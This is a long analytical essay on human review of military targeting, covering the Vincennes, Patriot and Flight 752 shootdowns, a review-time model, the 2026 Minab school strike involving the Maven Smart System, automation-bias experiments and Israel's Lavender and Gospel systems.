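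USS Sides, another ship about 18 miles away, judged the aircraft non-hostile only seconds before the Vincennes fired, according to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*. In a routine exchange a minute earlier, the two crews could have found out that they disagreed.

Earlier choices created some of the pressure. The Vincennes had approached the gunboats at high speed after one of them fired at its helicopter, and the battle that followed took up the captain's attention. The chairman nevertheless held Iran principally responsible, for starting the fight and letting an airliner fly into it. The American military was judging its own ship, so his conclusion deserves less weight than the times and altitudes on the tapes.

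### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot, the American ground-based air-defence system, has two modes, which Hawley (2017) describes in *Patriot Wars*. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it, which makes it an autonomous weapon system with a human on the loop. Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, had warned against relying on the automatic mode long before the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

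On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They launched a missile that killed both airmen. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) found that the jet's identification transponder had a fault, so it did not answer the battery's query. The classification criteria in Patriot's computer were also too broad, covering anti-radiation missiles from around the world rather than only those Iraq was known to have.

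The Patriot battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a partial picture of the aircraft around them. The British board concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (DVIDS, 2004) reports that the American inquiry found the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement.

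Commanders then tried to give people a chance to check targets again before firing by telling batteries to keep their launchers on standby, which prevented them from firing even in automatic mode. A Patriot shot down the US Navy jet in April under this arrangement. Interference had produced a false ballistic-missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready". According to Hawley, the officer meant only to prepare for a possible shot. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so once the launchers were ready, the first available one fired.

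These two shootings made up 18% of Patriot's engagements in the war, by the U.S. Army Research Laboratory's count. The other nine engagements were against Iraqi ballistic missiles, none of which caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, or more than 4,000 for every missile. It judged that a largely automatic procedure would suit a heavy missile attack but was poorly suited to airspace crowded with friendly aircraft.

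The board recommended more operator control, but operators also need the skill to use it. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted that Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and that some of their skills in tracking aircraft had "atrophied". An Army general described the job to Hawley's organisation as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks ballistic-missile engagements are too fast and complex for people to control each step, so switching off the automatic mode would weaken missile defence.

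### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752

At about 02:00 on 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops. It expected retaliation, so it put its air defences on high alert. About four hours later, a missile unit near Tehran's international airport shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 and killed all 176 people on board.

The Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021) gives a timeline whose key times come from Iran's reports. The airliner took off at 06:12. At 06:13:56 the operator of the missile unit classified it as a threat, probably mistaking it for a cruise missile. Iran said he tried to notify a coordination centre at 06:14:19 but the message did not get through. He fired at 06:14:39 and again at 06:15:09. On this account, a person identified the target and launched both missiles,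 so the weapon was not acting autonomously.

An Iranian general said that the operator had "10 seconds to decide". According to the published times, 43 seconds passed between the classification and the first launch, including 20 seconds after the failed message, and another 30 seconds passed before the second launch. Iran's final report blamed the operator for firing without permission. BBC News' *Ukraine rejects Iran's final report on downing of flight PS752* reports that Ukraine called the Iranian report a "cynical attempt" to conceal the truth. The Canadian investigators had no information contradicting the claim that he lacked permission, but they could not confirm that he had tried to send the message.

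The unit's direction indicator was probably 105 degrees out of alignment, so an airliner climbing away from the airport, which was southeast of the unit, seemed to be approaching from the southwest, the direction of Iraq. The operator was unlikely to discover this in the final 20 seconds, but he and his commanders had hours to notice it beforehand. Nine flights had left the airport that day before Flight 752. Four of them left after the unit's last reported move at 04:54, and the misalignment would probably have made those four appear in the wrong place too.

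The military also knew about the airliner in advance. The joint civil-military centre received a request to clear the flight at 05:54, 18 minutes before take-off, and the military approved it. The Government of Canada found no evidence of whether anyone passed the flight's details to the missile unit. The operator may have believed that he had only seconds, but Iran could have grounded civilian flights that night and instead decided to keep the airspace over Tehran open. Canada lost 55 citizens in the crash and relied partly on classified intelligence that outsiders cannot check, but the open airspace and the earlier departures are on the public record.

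### How much a longer review finds

A simple model shows how the length of a review affects the chance of catching a mistake. Suppose a target is civilian and some fact would prove it. The probability P that reviewers find this fact is:

P = r(1 − e^(−t/T))

In this formula, r is the probability that the fact is in a source the reviewers can reach, T is the average time they need to find a reachable fact, t is the length of the review, and e is about 2.718. The model assumes that reviewers who have not yet found a reachable fact are equally likely to find it in any given minute. Each extra minute adds less to the chance of finding the fact than the one before, because reviewers are more likely to have found it already. The table uses T = 30 minutes.

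| Length of review | Fact always reachable (r = 1) | Fact reachable half the time (r = 0.5) | Fact never reachable (r = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 1% | Under 1% | 0% |
| 3 minutes | 10% | 5% | 0% |
| 1 hour | 86% | 43% | 0% |
| 4 hours | Over 99% | 50% | 0% |

More time doesn't help when no source within reach contains the fact. Because the formula multiplies the factors for time and sources, improving one helps little when the other is low. With r at 0.5, extending a review from one hour to four raises the chance of success from 43% to 50%. Better sources that raised r to 0.8 would give a one-hour review a 69% chance of success.

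The average search time matters just as much in an emergency. If a fact takes ten seconds to find on average, a 20-second review has an 86% chance of finding it. The altitude of Iran Air 655 was such a fact, and the captain decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first false report of a descent. The model assumes that reviewers are searching, but the adviser missed the altitude because he did not look for it. The model would overstate the value of the long watch on Zemari Ahmadi's car in Kabul for the same reason.

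### Reviewing a thousand targets

Suppose an army wants to attack 1,000 targets in a day and has 20 reviewers, each working 12 hours. Together they have 240 hours, or 14.4 minutes per target. Giving each target four hours of one reviewer's time would take 4,000 hours, or about 333 reviewers.

If 50 of the 1,000 targets are mistakes, and the facts that would reveal them can all be found in an average of 30 minutes, the 20 reviewers will catch about 19 mistakes and miss 31. If new software doubles the list to 2,000 targets with the same error rate, each target gets 7.2 minutes, and the reviewers miss about 79 of the 100 mistakes. Doubling the number of targets therefore multiplies the number of missed mistakes by about two and a half.

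Software can also speed up the review, for instance by putting the newest image and the no-strike list on one screen. If it cuts the average search time to 10 minutes, the reviewers of the longer list will miss about 49 mistakes. They will catch a larger share than before, but the army will still attack more civilian targets by mistake than it did with the shorter list, because it is attacking twice as many targets. Careful work on a file weeks earlier may also shorten the final check, if the reviewers know what could have changed since. An army that chooses its own list can limit it to the number of targets its reviewers can handle.

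### When speed saves civilians

Attacking quickly can save civilians if the target is briefly alone. Suppose the rocket launcher is crossing an empty field and will soon park among houses. There is a 10% chance that it is really a truck carrying two civilians, so an immediate attack would kill 0.2 civilians on average. Waiting would let analysts reduce the chance of a mistake to 1%, but an attack in the town would also kill one bystander on average. Waiting would therefore kill 1.02 civilians on average, about five times as many.

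The argument that striking quickly saves civilians depends on what the attacker would do later. If the attacker would refuse to strike the launcher once it was among houses, waiting would not lead to a deadlier attack. Striking immediately would then save civilians only if the launcher, left alone, would kill more of them than the strike puts at risk. A commander who says that it was now or never should therefore be able to say what harm the launcher would have done if it had not been attacked.

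Acting quickly is easier to justify when a missile is about to hit a town, because nobody can delay the impact. Patriot's record against the nine Iraqi missiles shows that a fast, largely automatic defence can work. Its two mistakes show that the danger to others depends on what other aircraft are nearby. If no airliners or friendly aircraft are within range, a false alarm may waste only an interceptor, although falling debris can still hurt people on the ground.

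Armed forces can do much of the checking before a crew has to decide whether to fire. After the 2003 shootings, the Defense Science Board called for safe return corridors for aircraft, and the commander who reviewed the Ministry of Defence inquiry wanted every aircraft to test its transponder with a control authority after take-off. Planners can also identify a launcher and map the houses along its route days before it reaches the open field. The crew can then fire within seconds because planners have already identified the target.

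## What went wrong in the strike on the Minab school?

The United States attacked the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, apparently because a US database still listed the school as part of a naval base. US intelligence had kept the site on file for more than a decade, so American planners had years to check it. Officials have since said that the target passed through the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system whose role in the attack was still unconfirmed in March. People approved the target, and no published account shows that a machine decided to attack.

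### The unpublished inquiry

In March, the Pentagon opened a formal investigation led by a general from outside the chain of command of those involved, according to Lawfare. Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) reports that in May Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, which carried out the strike, said it was "coming to an end". By mid-October, advisers to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth planned to withhold the report at least until after the November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress contained clauses meant to force its release. No news of a release had appeared by November 2026.

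Until the Pentagon publishes the report, the physical evidence is the most reliable, because outsiders can examine the satellite images, videos and missile fragments themselves. A UN fact-finding mission on Iran used such material, along with interviews, for the conclusions it published in September. Most information about decisions inside the military comes from unnamed officials. Outsiders cannot check these accounts, and some officials may want to shift the blame to another office or to the software. The most detailed investigation so far is *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), for which Bloomberg reporters interviewed officials who worked on the inquiry.

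### How a school stayed on the target list

Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the neighbouring base of the Revolutionary Guard's navy as one compound, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Amnesty International found that a wall was built between them at some point from 2013 to 2016 (Livingstone, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, 2026). Human Rights Watch reads the images as showing that the grounds were renovated, the watchtowers removed and a separate entrance made in 2016 and 2017, according to Inkstick. A commercial image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. Investigations cited by ProPublica found that public maps had labelled the building a school since at least 2013. The dates in these analyses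 differ by a year or two, but all of them indicate that the site had looked like a school for years.

An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019, according to officials cited by Bloomberg, but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database. That database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Its automated successor is years behind schedule. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the entry. It is unclear how explicit the analyst's note was. The Decoder's headline says the note identified the site as a school, while the Los Angeles Times mentions only remarks about modifications.

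The New York Times reported in June that targeting officials had used a seven-year-old image that did not show a school, according to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*. That is hard to reconcile with the 2018 commercial picture, unless the officials' image was less clear or nobody looked at it closely.

Three unnamed sources told CNN that the platform for developing targets contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence. Senior officers also received messages that the information behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted", as Consortium News' *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (2026) relays. Two of the sources said that commanders went ahead out of "expediency", to avoid significantly delaying the target lists. Analysts could not update all the information before the war began.

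By contrast, officials in the Pentagon inquiry told Bloomberg that confidence in the site's military classification stayed high as it passed from analysts to lawyers and commanders, according to The New Indian Express. Both accounts could be true if the warnings were about the age of the target list in general and the people handling the Minab file saw no particular reason to doubt it. Only the full report is likely to settle whether anyone read a warning about this site and approved the target anyway.

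### The attack and its victims

American and Israeli air strikes began across Iran at 9.45 that morning, local time. It was a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. A resident of Minab told Amnesty International (2026) that staff started calling parents at around 10.00 to ask them to collect their children. The provincial governor said that the school was hit at 10.45, while the UN mission puts the strike between 10.30 and 11.30.

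According to Bloomberg, two Tomahawk missiles hit the school building and its grounds. The UN mission also found two hits on the school. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026) reports that the first missile struck the lower floor and the second struck the upper floor, where children had moved. Just Security instead describes three strikes, the second on a room where pupils were sheltering and the third probably close by. The Associated Press said only that "at least one" American missile hit the school, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. Some reports give larger numbers that include hits on the naval base. The UN mission counted seven detonation points across both sites, and Human Rights Watch (2026) counted at least eight.

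Reports of the death toll differ too. KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* cites an early figure from Iranian state media of 168 children and 14 teachers, but other reports treat 168 as the total. Iranian authorities told the New York Times that at least 175 people had died, which many news reports repeated in March. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) gives two lower counts that distinguish the groups of victims.

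| Who counted | Killed | Children among them | Where reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media | 182 | 168 | KSL |
| Iranian state media, in another report | 168 | Most of them | Gulf News |
| Minab's prosecutor | 156 | 120 | Shalev |
| Independent investigators | 157 | 123 | Shalev |
| Bloomberg | More than 150 | At least 123 | Los Angeles Times |

The last three counts nearly agree, so about 155 dead, some 120 of them children, is the best-supported estimate.

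The United States has not formally accepted responsibility, although Cooper acknowledged in May that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. No other party to the war is known to have Tomahawks. In July, President Trump said he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened.

The UN mission concluded that the school building was "the intended point of impact" and that neither a stray missile nor collateral damage explained the destruction. This means the Americans aimed at the building, but it does not establish that they knew it was a school. As Bo had argued from the preliminary findings in March, the strike was therefore an attack on a misidentified civilian site rather than collateral damage in the strict sense.

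The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It said the American failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". The finding is not legally binding, and the mission had no access to the Pentagon's deliberations. The White House and the State Department rejected the finding, mainly by criticizing the UN Human Rights Council, which had set up the mission. They offered no other explanation of the damage.

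### What the Maven Smart System did

Maven, made by the company Palantir, combines more than 150 streams of data into a single picture of the battlefield. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how commanders can use it to list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by importance. It can then recommend a unit and a weapon for each attack. Once damage reports arrive, it can produce a new list within minutes. Since late 2024 it has included Claude, a language model from Anthropic, which later fell out with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons and surveillance.

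Before the war, staff entered the Minab site into Maven with its old classification, and the system listed it among the targets recommended for the first day. Officials told Bloomberg that preparing such lists had taken hours in earlier conflicts and that Maven reduced much of the work to several minutes. The work they described included checking how proposed targets fitted the aims of the operation. Their account does not show that anyone verified the school in a few minutes, or how long each later reviewer spent on it.

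The rest of the process was also hurried. The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming first assault, and planners hoped to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. Staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets within days, according to The New Indian Express. American forces hit over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day.

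Officials who spoke to Bloomberg said that some people at Central Command relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. The officials couldn't explain where this expectation came from. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that no evidence showed its software was at fault. The company has a commercial interest in denying fault, but its denial doesn't contradict the officials' account, since Maven could have worked as the contract required while its users relied on it for a check it didn't perform.

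After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and looks for facts that would rule it out. One person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the function had already found some anomalies. If so, software can make this kind of check, but nobody has published evidence that the new function would have found the school.

Officials have also disagreed about how much the technology contributed to the mistake. In March, some told the New York Times that it was probably "human error in wartime" and unlikely to be the result of new technology. By September, officials in the inquiry cited over-reliance on AI as one of several causes. Cooper said in March that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot. Nothing published about Minab contradicts him, but his statement leaves open how carefully they checked the software's output.

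### The review that did not happen

The Los Angeles Times reported that Hegseth's cuts left fewer than 20 people across several of the teams that advise commanders on protecting civilians. Bloomberg and ProPublica reported that Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one. According to Hvylya, The Economist put that team at a third of its former size, perhaps because it counted the refilled posts.

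WBHM's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* explains that these teams work on no-strike lists and help confirm that targets are military sites. Officials in the inquiry said no team member reviewed the Minab site. They blamed the cuts and a decision to leave the remaining staff out of planning and operations. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory. It is not publicly known whether the school was on the no-strike list.

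Central Command may also have skipped "target vetting", an optional check in US targeting doctrine on the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether the review included this check. A former senior intelligence official said that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

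### Which remedies would have stopped the strike?

Requiring human approval would not have prevented the strike, because people had already approved the target. According to Bloomberg, the target went through a process that normally includes analysts, image specialists, lawyers and commanders. Any of them could have asked for proof that the building still belonged to the navy. They apparently trusted the classification they received, so several approvals relied on the same mistake. Another approval would have helped only if the person giving it had consulted a source outside the file.

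A minimum review time would probably have failed too, unless reviewers were also told what to look for. An extra hour with an old image and a wrong label would have given them little reason to change their minds. As the review-time model in the previous section assumes, extra time helps only people who are searching for the missing fact. Here the fact was easy to find, and a few minutes might have been enough if a rule had made each reviewer compare the site with a recent image and a public map.

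Slowing the campaign might have saved the school, since CNN's sources said commanders bypassed the warnings to avoid delay, but only if staff had used the time to re-verify old targets. The entry had been wrong for about nine years, and nobody had corrected it, even though there was no rush to war for most of that time.

Commanders could also have struck fewer targets and still kept surprise. The best military argument for the fast tempo is that a small first wave would have given Iran time to move or fire its launchers. This is a reason to attack known launchers at once, but a weak reason to include a building whose present use nobody had confirmed. A quick check of the whole list would also have taken little staff time. If comparing one target with a new image and a map takes five minutes, checking 1,000 targets takes about 83 hours, or one 12-hour day for seven people. Such a check would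 have missed many hidden civilians, but it would have had a good chance of identifying a school with a painted playground.

Linking the databases would probably have stopped the strike if a conflict between two records automatically suspended a target. The 2019 note would then have reached the people preparing the attack, and somebody would have had to explain the new walls and entrance. If the link had only added another alert, commanders could have bypassed it, as they reportedly did with the alerts about old intelligence. Linking databases also helps only if an analyst has noticed and recorded a building's conversion.

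A maximum age for intelligence would not have depended on the analyst's note. Even a five-year limit would have excluded the Minab site if the image was seven years old, as the New York Times reported. The rule would have had to block the target rather than just warn about it, since a warning about age reportedly existed and failed. It would also have had to specify what counts as an update, because a new photograph of the building can make the file look current without showing who uses the building. If the rule had also required recent evidence of military use, it would very probably have prevented the attack, and it depends less on luck than the other remedies. It would also have removed other targets, including some that were military, from the first day's list until analysts could recheck them.

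A civilian-harm review would probably also have worked if the team had enough people. Former staff told ProPublica that they would have started mapping civilian sites months earlier, when commanders first asked for plans. They have a reason to defend their old programme, and the officials in the inquiry were less sure that a review would have raised questions about the site. But finding schools near a target is a basic part of the job, and this one was on public maps.

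If each review takes half an hour and staff work 12-hour days, ten people need about four days to review 1,000 targets, while one person needs about six weeks.

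## Does a brief human check protect civilians?

People approved the attack on the Minab school. A human check protects civilians only if the reviewer refuses some mistaken targets that would otherwise be attacked. Counting refusals does not show whether this happens. Suppose decision-support software recommends 1,000 targets, of which 100 are civilian. The table compares four reviewers, using illustrative numbers.

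| Reviewer | Civilian targets attacked | All targets attacked | Share of attacks that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 100 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Refuses one target in ten at random | 90 | 900 | 10% |
| Refuses half the civilian targets and 5% of the military ones | 50 | 905 | 5.5% |
| Refuses 90% of the civilian targets and 5% of the military ones | 10 | 865 | 1.2% |

A reviewer who refuses 100 attacks at random looks conscientious, but each remaining attack is as likely to be a mistake as before. To reduce that likelihood, a reviewer has to refuse civilian targets more often than military ones, which requires some way to tell when the software is wrong.

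### What a reviewer needs

Suppose the software has labelled a crane truck as a rocket launcher. To catch the mistake, the reviewer needs evidence that does not come from the software, such as a newer image or a call to a nearby unit, because the video the software misread may mislead the reviewer too. The reviewer also needs enough time to examine the evidence, and has to know what a launcher looks like and where the software tends to fail. The reviewer must be able to stop the attack by objecting, and refusing must not harm the reviewer's career. If officers have to justify every refusal to an impatient commander but never an approval, they will tend to approve.

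When any of these conditions is missing, people are more likely to show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. This bias produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, for example by approving the crane truck. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning, as when a planner assumes a file is current because nothing flagged it as old.

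A reviewer with no other evidence may reasonably treat the software's recommendation as the best information available. Time pressure also encourages people to rely on software. Engineers studying a program for planning Tomahawk missile strikes found that users used its automation significantly more often when they had less time. A test of another interface, for retargeting Tomahawks, found that more automation did not necessarily improve controllers' performance. Reviewers who lack skill cannot recognise a bad recommendation, and those who cannot refuse a recommendation, or who expect to suffer for refusing, have little reason to look for mistakes.

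Good software can make the problem worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people made more of these errors when the automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. People who rarely find a mistake tend to stop looking, so when an army improves its software, its reviewers may catch a smaller share of the remaining mistakes.

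### Experiments with wrong advice

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people would reverse a decision to kill because a robot disagreed. In each of 12 rounds, volunteers saw eight greyscale images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the volunteers had to remember which symbol it had carried. After they answered, a robot agreed or disagreed at random, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children, and the robot had told them it was fallible.

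| Result | Laboratory, 135 people | Online, 423 people |
|---|---|---|
| First identification correct | 72% | 65% |
| Changed the identification when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Reversed the decision about firing when the robot disagreed | 62% | 67% |
| Final identification correct when the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |

If the volunteers had ignored the robot, they would have stayed about as accurate as they were at first. The robot also misled them when it agreed, raising their confidence by about 16 percentage points, even though its agreement was random and therefore no evidence that they were right.

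The volunteers could not check the robot, because the symbol was gone. The online group also rated the robot as more capable than themselves, at 3.8 out of 5 against 2.9. If that rating had been right, following the robot would have been sensible. The volunteers were in much the same position as an officer who sees only a name and a score on a screen.

In another experiment, people could still see what they were judging. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by features such as wing shape. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to answer. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. Participants changed their answer 23% of the time,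 and more often in the harder rounds.

The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was highest, at 25%, for people with a moderate amount of knowledge and experience of AI. It was 20% for those with the least and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people who know a little about AI overestimate how well they understand it. Switching measures how much people rely on advice, including when they were right to follow it.

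Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin ran the same experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful look was enough to identify the aircraft, the civilians switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 9.0% of rounds and the cadets in 3.9%. These percentages appear to be out of all rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was correct. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 18% for the civilians and 8% for the cadets, after adjusting for differences such as age and sex.

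The cadets switched in 8.5% of rounds when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. The advice was equally unreliable under both descriptions, though paying attention to testing is sensible. Labelling a military system "tested" could mislead officers in the same way if the tests did not cover the conditions they face.

### How well volunteers stand in for trained crews

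Experiments on volunteers may overstate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reports that many studies that found it used paid online workers on tasks they knew little about, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Three studies of experts doing familiar work found much weaker evidence of it, and the four studies that found none also used experts on suitable tasks. People may check a machine more carefully when the task is part of their job. Holbrook and colleagues say their game does not resemble real targeting procedures and call for studies of soldiers and police.

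The cadets' lower error rate fits this pattern, but it does not prove that military training caused the difference. The cadets had identified 77% of aircraft correctly in the practice rounds, compared with 52% for the civilians. They also knew more about AI and took the survey three years later. Cadets are not experienced officers, and nobody was pressing them to approve aircraft for attack.

Real crews face pressures that an experiment leaves out, such as being under fire or having a quota of targets to fill. Their software is also right more often than random advice, which makes it harder to stay alert. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that the design of cockpit systems contributes to automation bias even among highly trained pilots. The Patriot crews of 2003 were professionals too, but their training had taught them to trust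 the system. The experiments therefore do not give a reliable error rate for a real targeting cell, but they do show that people can see a mistake for themselves and still follow the machine.

### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

Israel's use of decision-support systems in Gaza is the best-known reported case of hurried human approval. One system, the Gospel, searches surveillance data for buildings and equipment that may belong to an enemy and sends recommendations to an analyst. Aviv Kohavi, who headed the Israeli military until 2023, said that its targeting division had once found about 50 targets a year in Gaza but produced 100 a day in the war of May 2021. Another system, Lavender, marks people. +972 Magazine's *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide* describes it as ranking Gaza's whole population by how likely each person was to be a militant.

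The magazine's reporter, Yuval Abraham, interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for an investigation published in April 2024. According to the passage reprinted by Longreads (2024), the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists early in the war without checking why people were listed or examining the raw intelligence. One officer said he usually spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to confirm it was a man. The army reportedly knew that Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases and sometimes marked people with only loose links to militant groups. Ynet, an Israeli news site, reports that an intelligence unit checked a random sample and found the system 90% accurate, and that the army then approved it for extensive use.

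If a tenth of the 37,000 people Lavender marked at one stage were marked by mistake, the list wrongly included about 3,700 people. Checking that a target is male might reveal that a woman is now using a fighter's old phone, but it wouldn't protect a civilian man who resembles a fighter in the data. At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve all 37,000 names in about 17 twelve-hour days, so this kind of review would hardly have slowed the bombing.

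The officers also described pressure to approve targets. One told the reporters that superiors "were always pressuring us" to provide more, according to Ynet. Another defended the short reviews, saying that an army at war cannot spend much time investigating each junior fighter and has to accept some errors. Staff time is limited, but that does not explain why the army had to attack so many junior fighters before anyone had checked them properly.

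Even a perfect identity check would have left bystanders at risk. The Washington Times (2024), citing the Guardian's report on the same testimony, says two sources recalled being allowed to kill 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on a low-ranking militant early in the war. These strikes often used unguided bombs that destroyed entire homes. If the account is accurate, an officer could have confirmed that a man was a fighter and still approved a strike that would kill his family and neighbours.

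The Israeli military rejects this account. In a statement to the Guardian, published by the IDF, it said that it attacks only military targets and follows the rule of proportionality. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) quotes the military as calling Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. The military also said that its rules require analysts to make "independent examinations" of targets, according to an article reposted by the AI Incident Database. A spokesman denied that it had "automatically approved" any attack on a Hamas member with 15 to 20 expected casualties, but this does not rule out that officers approved such attacks case by case. The rule about independent examinations does not disprove the account either, since an officer could break the rule or satisfy it with a very short look.

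Some of the dispute concerns how long officers took to review targets. Kahn and colleagues, citing a Washington Post report of December 2024, think reviewers probably had more than seconds. They attribute the results to the level of confidence commanders chose to accept. If they are right, longer reviews under the same standard would still have passed many doubtful targets, and more of the responsibility lies with the commanders who set that standard. In January 2025, the IDF (2025) said in response to a New York Times investigation of the war's first weeks that such claims were inaccurate or lacked context.

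Both sides agree that a database called Lavender existed, and the Israeli military acknowledged in November 2023 that it used automatic tools to produce targets quickly. The accounts of 20-second reviews and permitted civilian deaths come from unnamed officers. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a paper from the British defence institute RUSI, judges that Israel used AI more for speed than for accuracy, but adds that outsiders cannot fully verify the claims without access to the systems.

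Reviewers' refusals are also useful to the people who build the software. After the 2021 war, the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a think tank, found that the Gospel had data on targets but not on objects that analysts had examined and rejected, because the analysts had discarded that intelligence. Keeping it would have given the engineers examples of the mistakes they most needed to prevent.

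### When people reject correct information

People can also endanger civilians by ignoring a machine that is right. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject reliable software. Kahn and colleagues report it in about 44% of rounds for the cadets and 45% for the civilian participants. Judging by the number of rounds they counted, these figures seem to include people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. The researchers also caution that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer, so the true rate may be much lower.

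They cite the shooting down of Iran Air 655 as a real case, saying that the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected its output. The American inquiry supports only the narrower claim that Aegis displayed the correct altitude and the crew misreported it or did not look. Believing the display might still have saved everyone on the aircraft. In the Minab case, commanders reportedly went ahead despite alerts that some intelligence was old.

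People may also trust a machine's description of a target more than its moral advice. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military ethical decisions, participants often doubted that a computer could understand right and wrong, and none of those advised by a robot mentioned following it blindly. But software rarely has to explicitly recommend killing. If it labels a man a militant, an officer may accept the label as fact and see the decision to attack as their own.

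Teaching reviewers to distrust all software would therefore create new dangers. A better rule would suspend an attack after a credible warning that civilians are present, until someone had investigated it, but would never treat a recommendation to attack as enough by itself. False warnings would let some military targets escape, and an enemy could try to trigger them deliberately. Waiting may be too dangerous when defending against an incoming missile, but for a house on a planned target list it usually only delays the attack.

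### Repairs to human review

One possible fix is to make people think before they see the machine's advice. Holbrook and colleagues propose this for life-or-death decisions but did not test it. They cite work by Buçinca and colleagues, who used similar methods to reduce overtrust in AI in a task about planning healthy meals. That result is encouraging, but it may not apply to officers, because meal planners can look at the ingredients and an officer may have no second source. Forced delay also doesn't help a reviewer who spends it waiting, as the review-time model shows.

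An army could hide the software's score until the reviewer has judged the target, but the volunteers in all the experiments answered before seeing the advice, and many still switched. A first answer protects civilians better if the reviewer cannot simply replace it. The system could record both judgements and send any disagreement to someone able to obtain new evidence. If 1,000 targets produced 50 disagreements, staff could spend their limited time on those 50 files. This method would miss cases in which the reviewer and the software made the same mistake.

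A second reviewer helps most when they do not know what the first one decided. In the West Point experiment, cadets changed their answers almost as often in response to a human analyst (6.1% of rounds) as to an AI (6.5%), so a colleague's approval can sway a reviewer much as software does. One of the two reviewers should also have to use a different source. Otherwise both may rely on the same mistake in the file, as the people who approved the Minab target apparently did.

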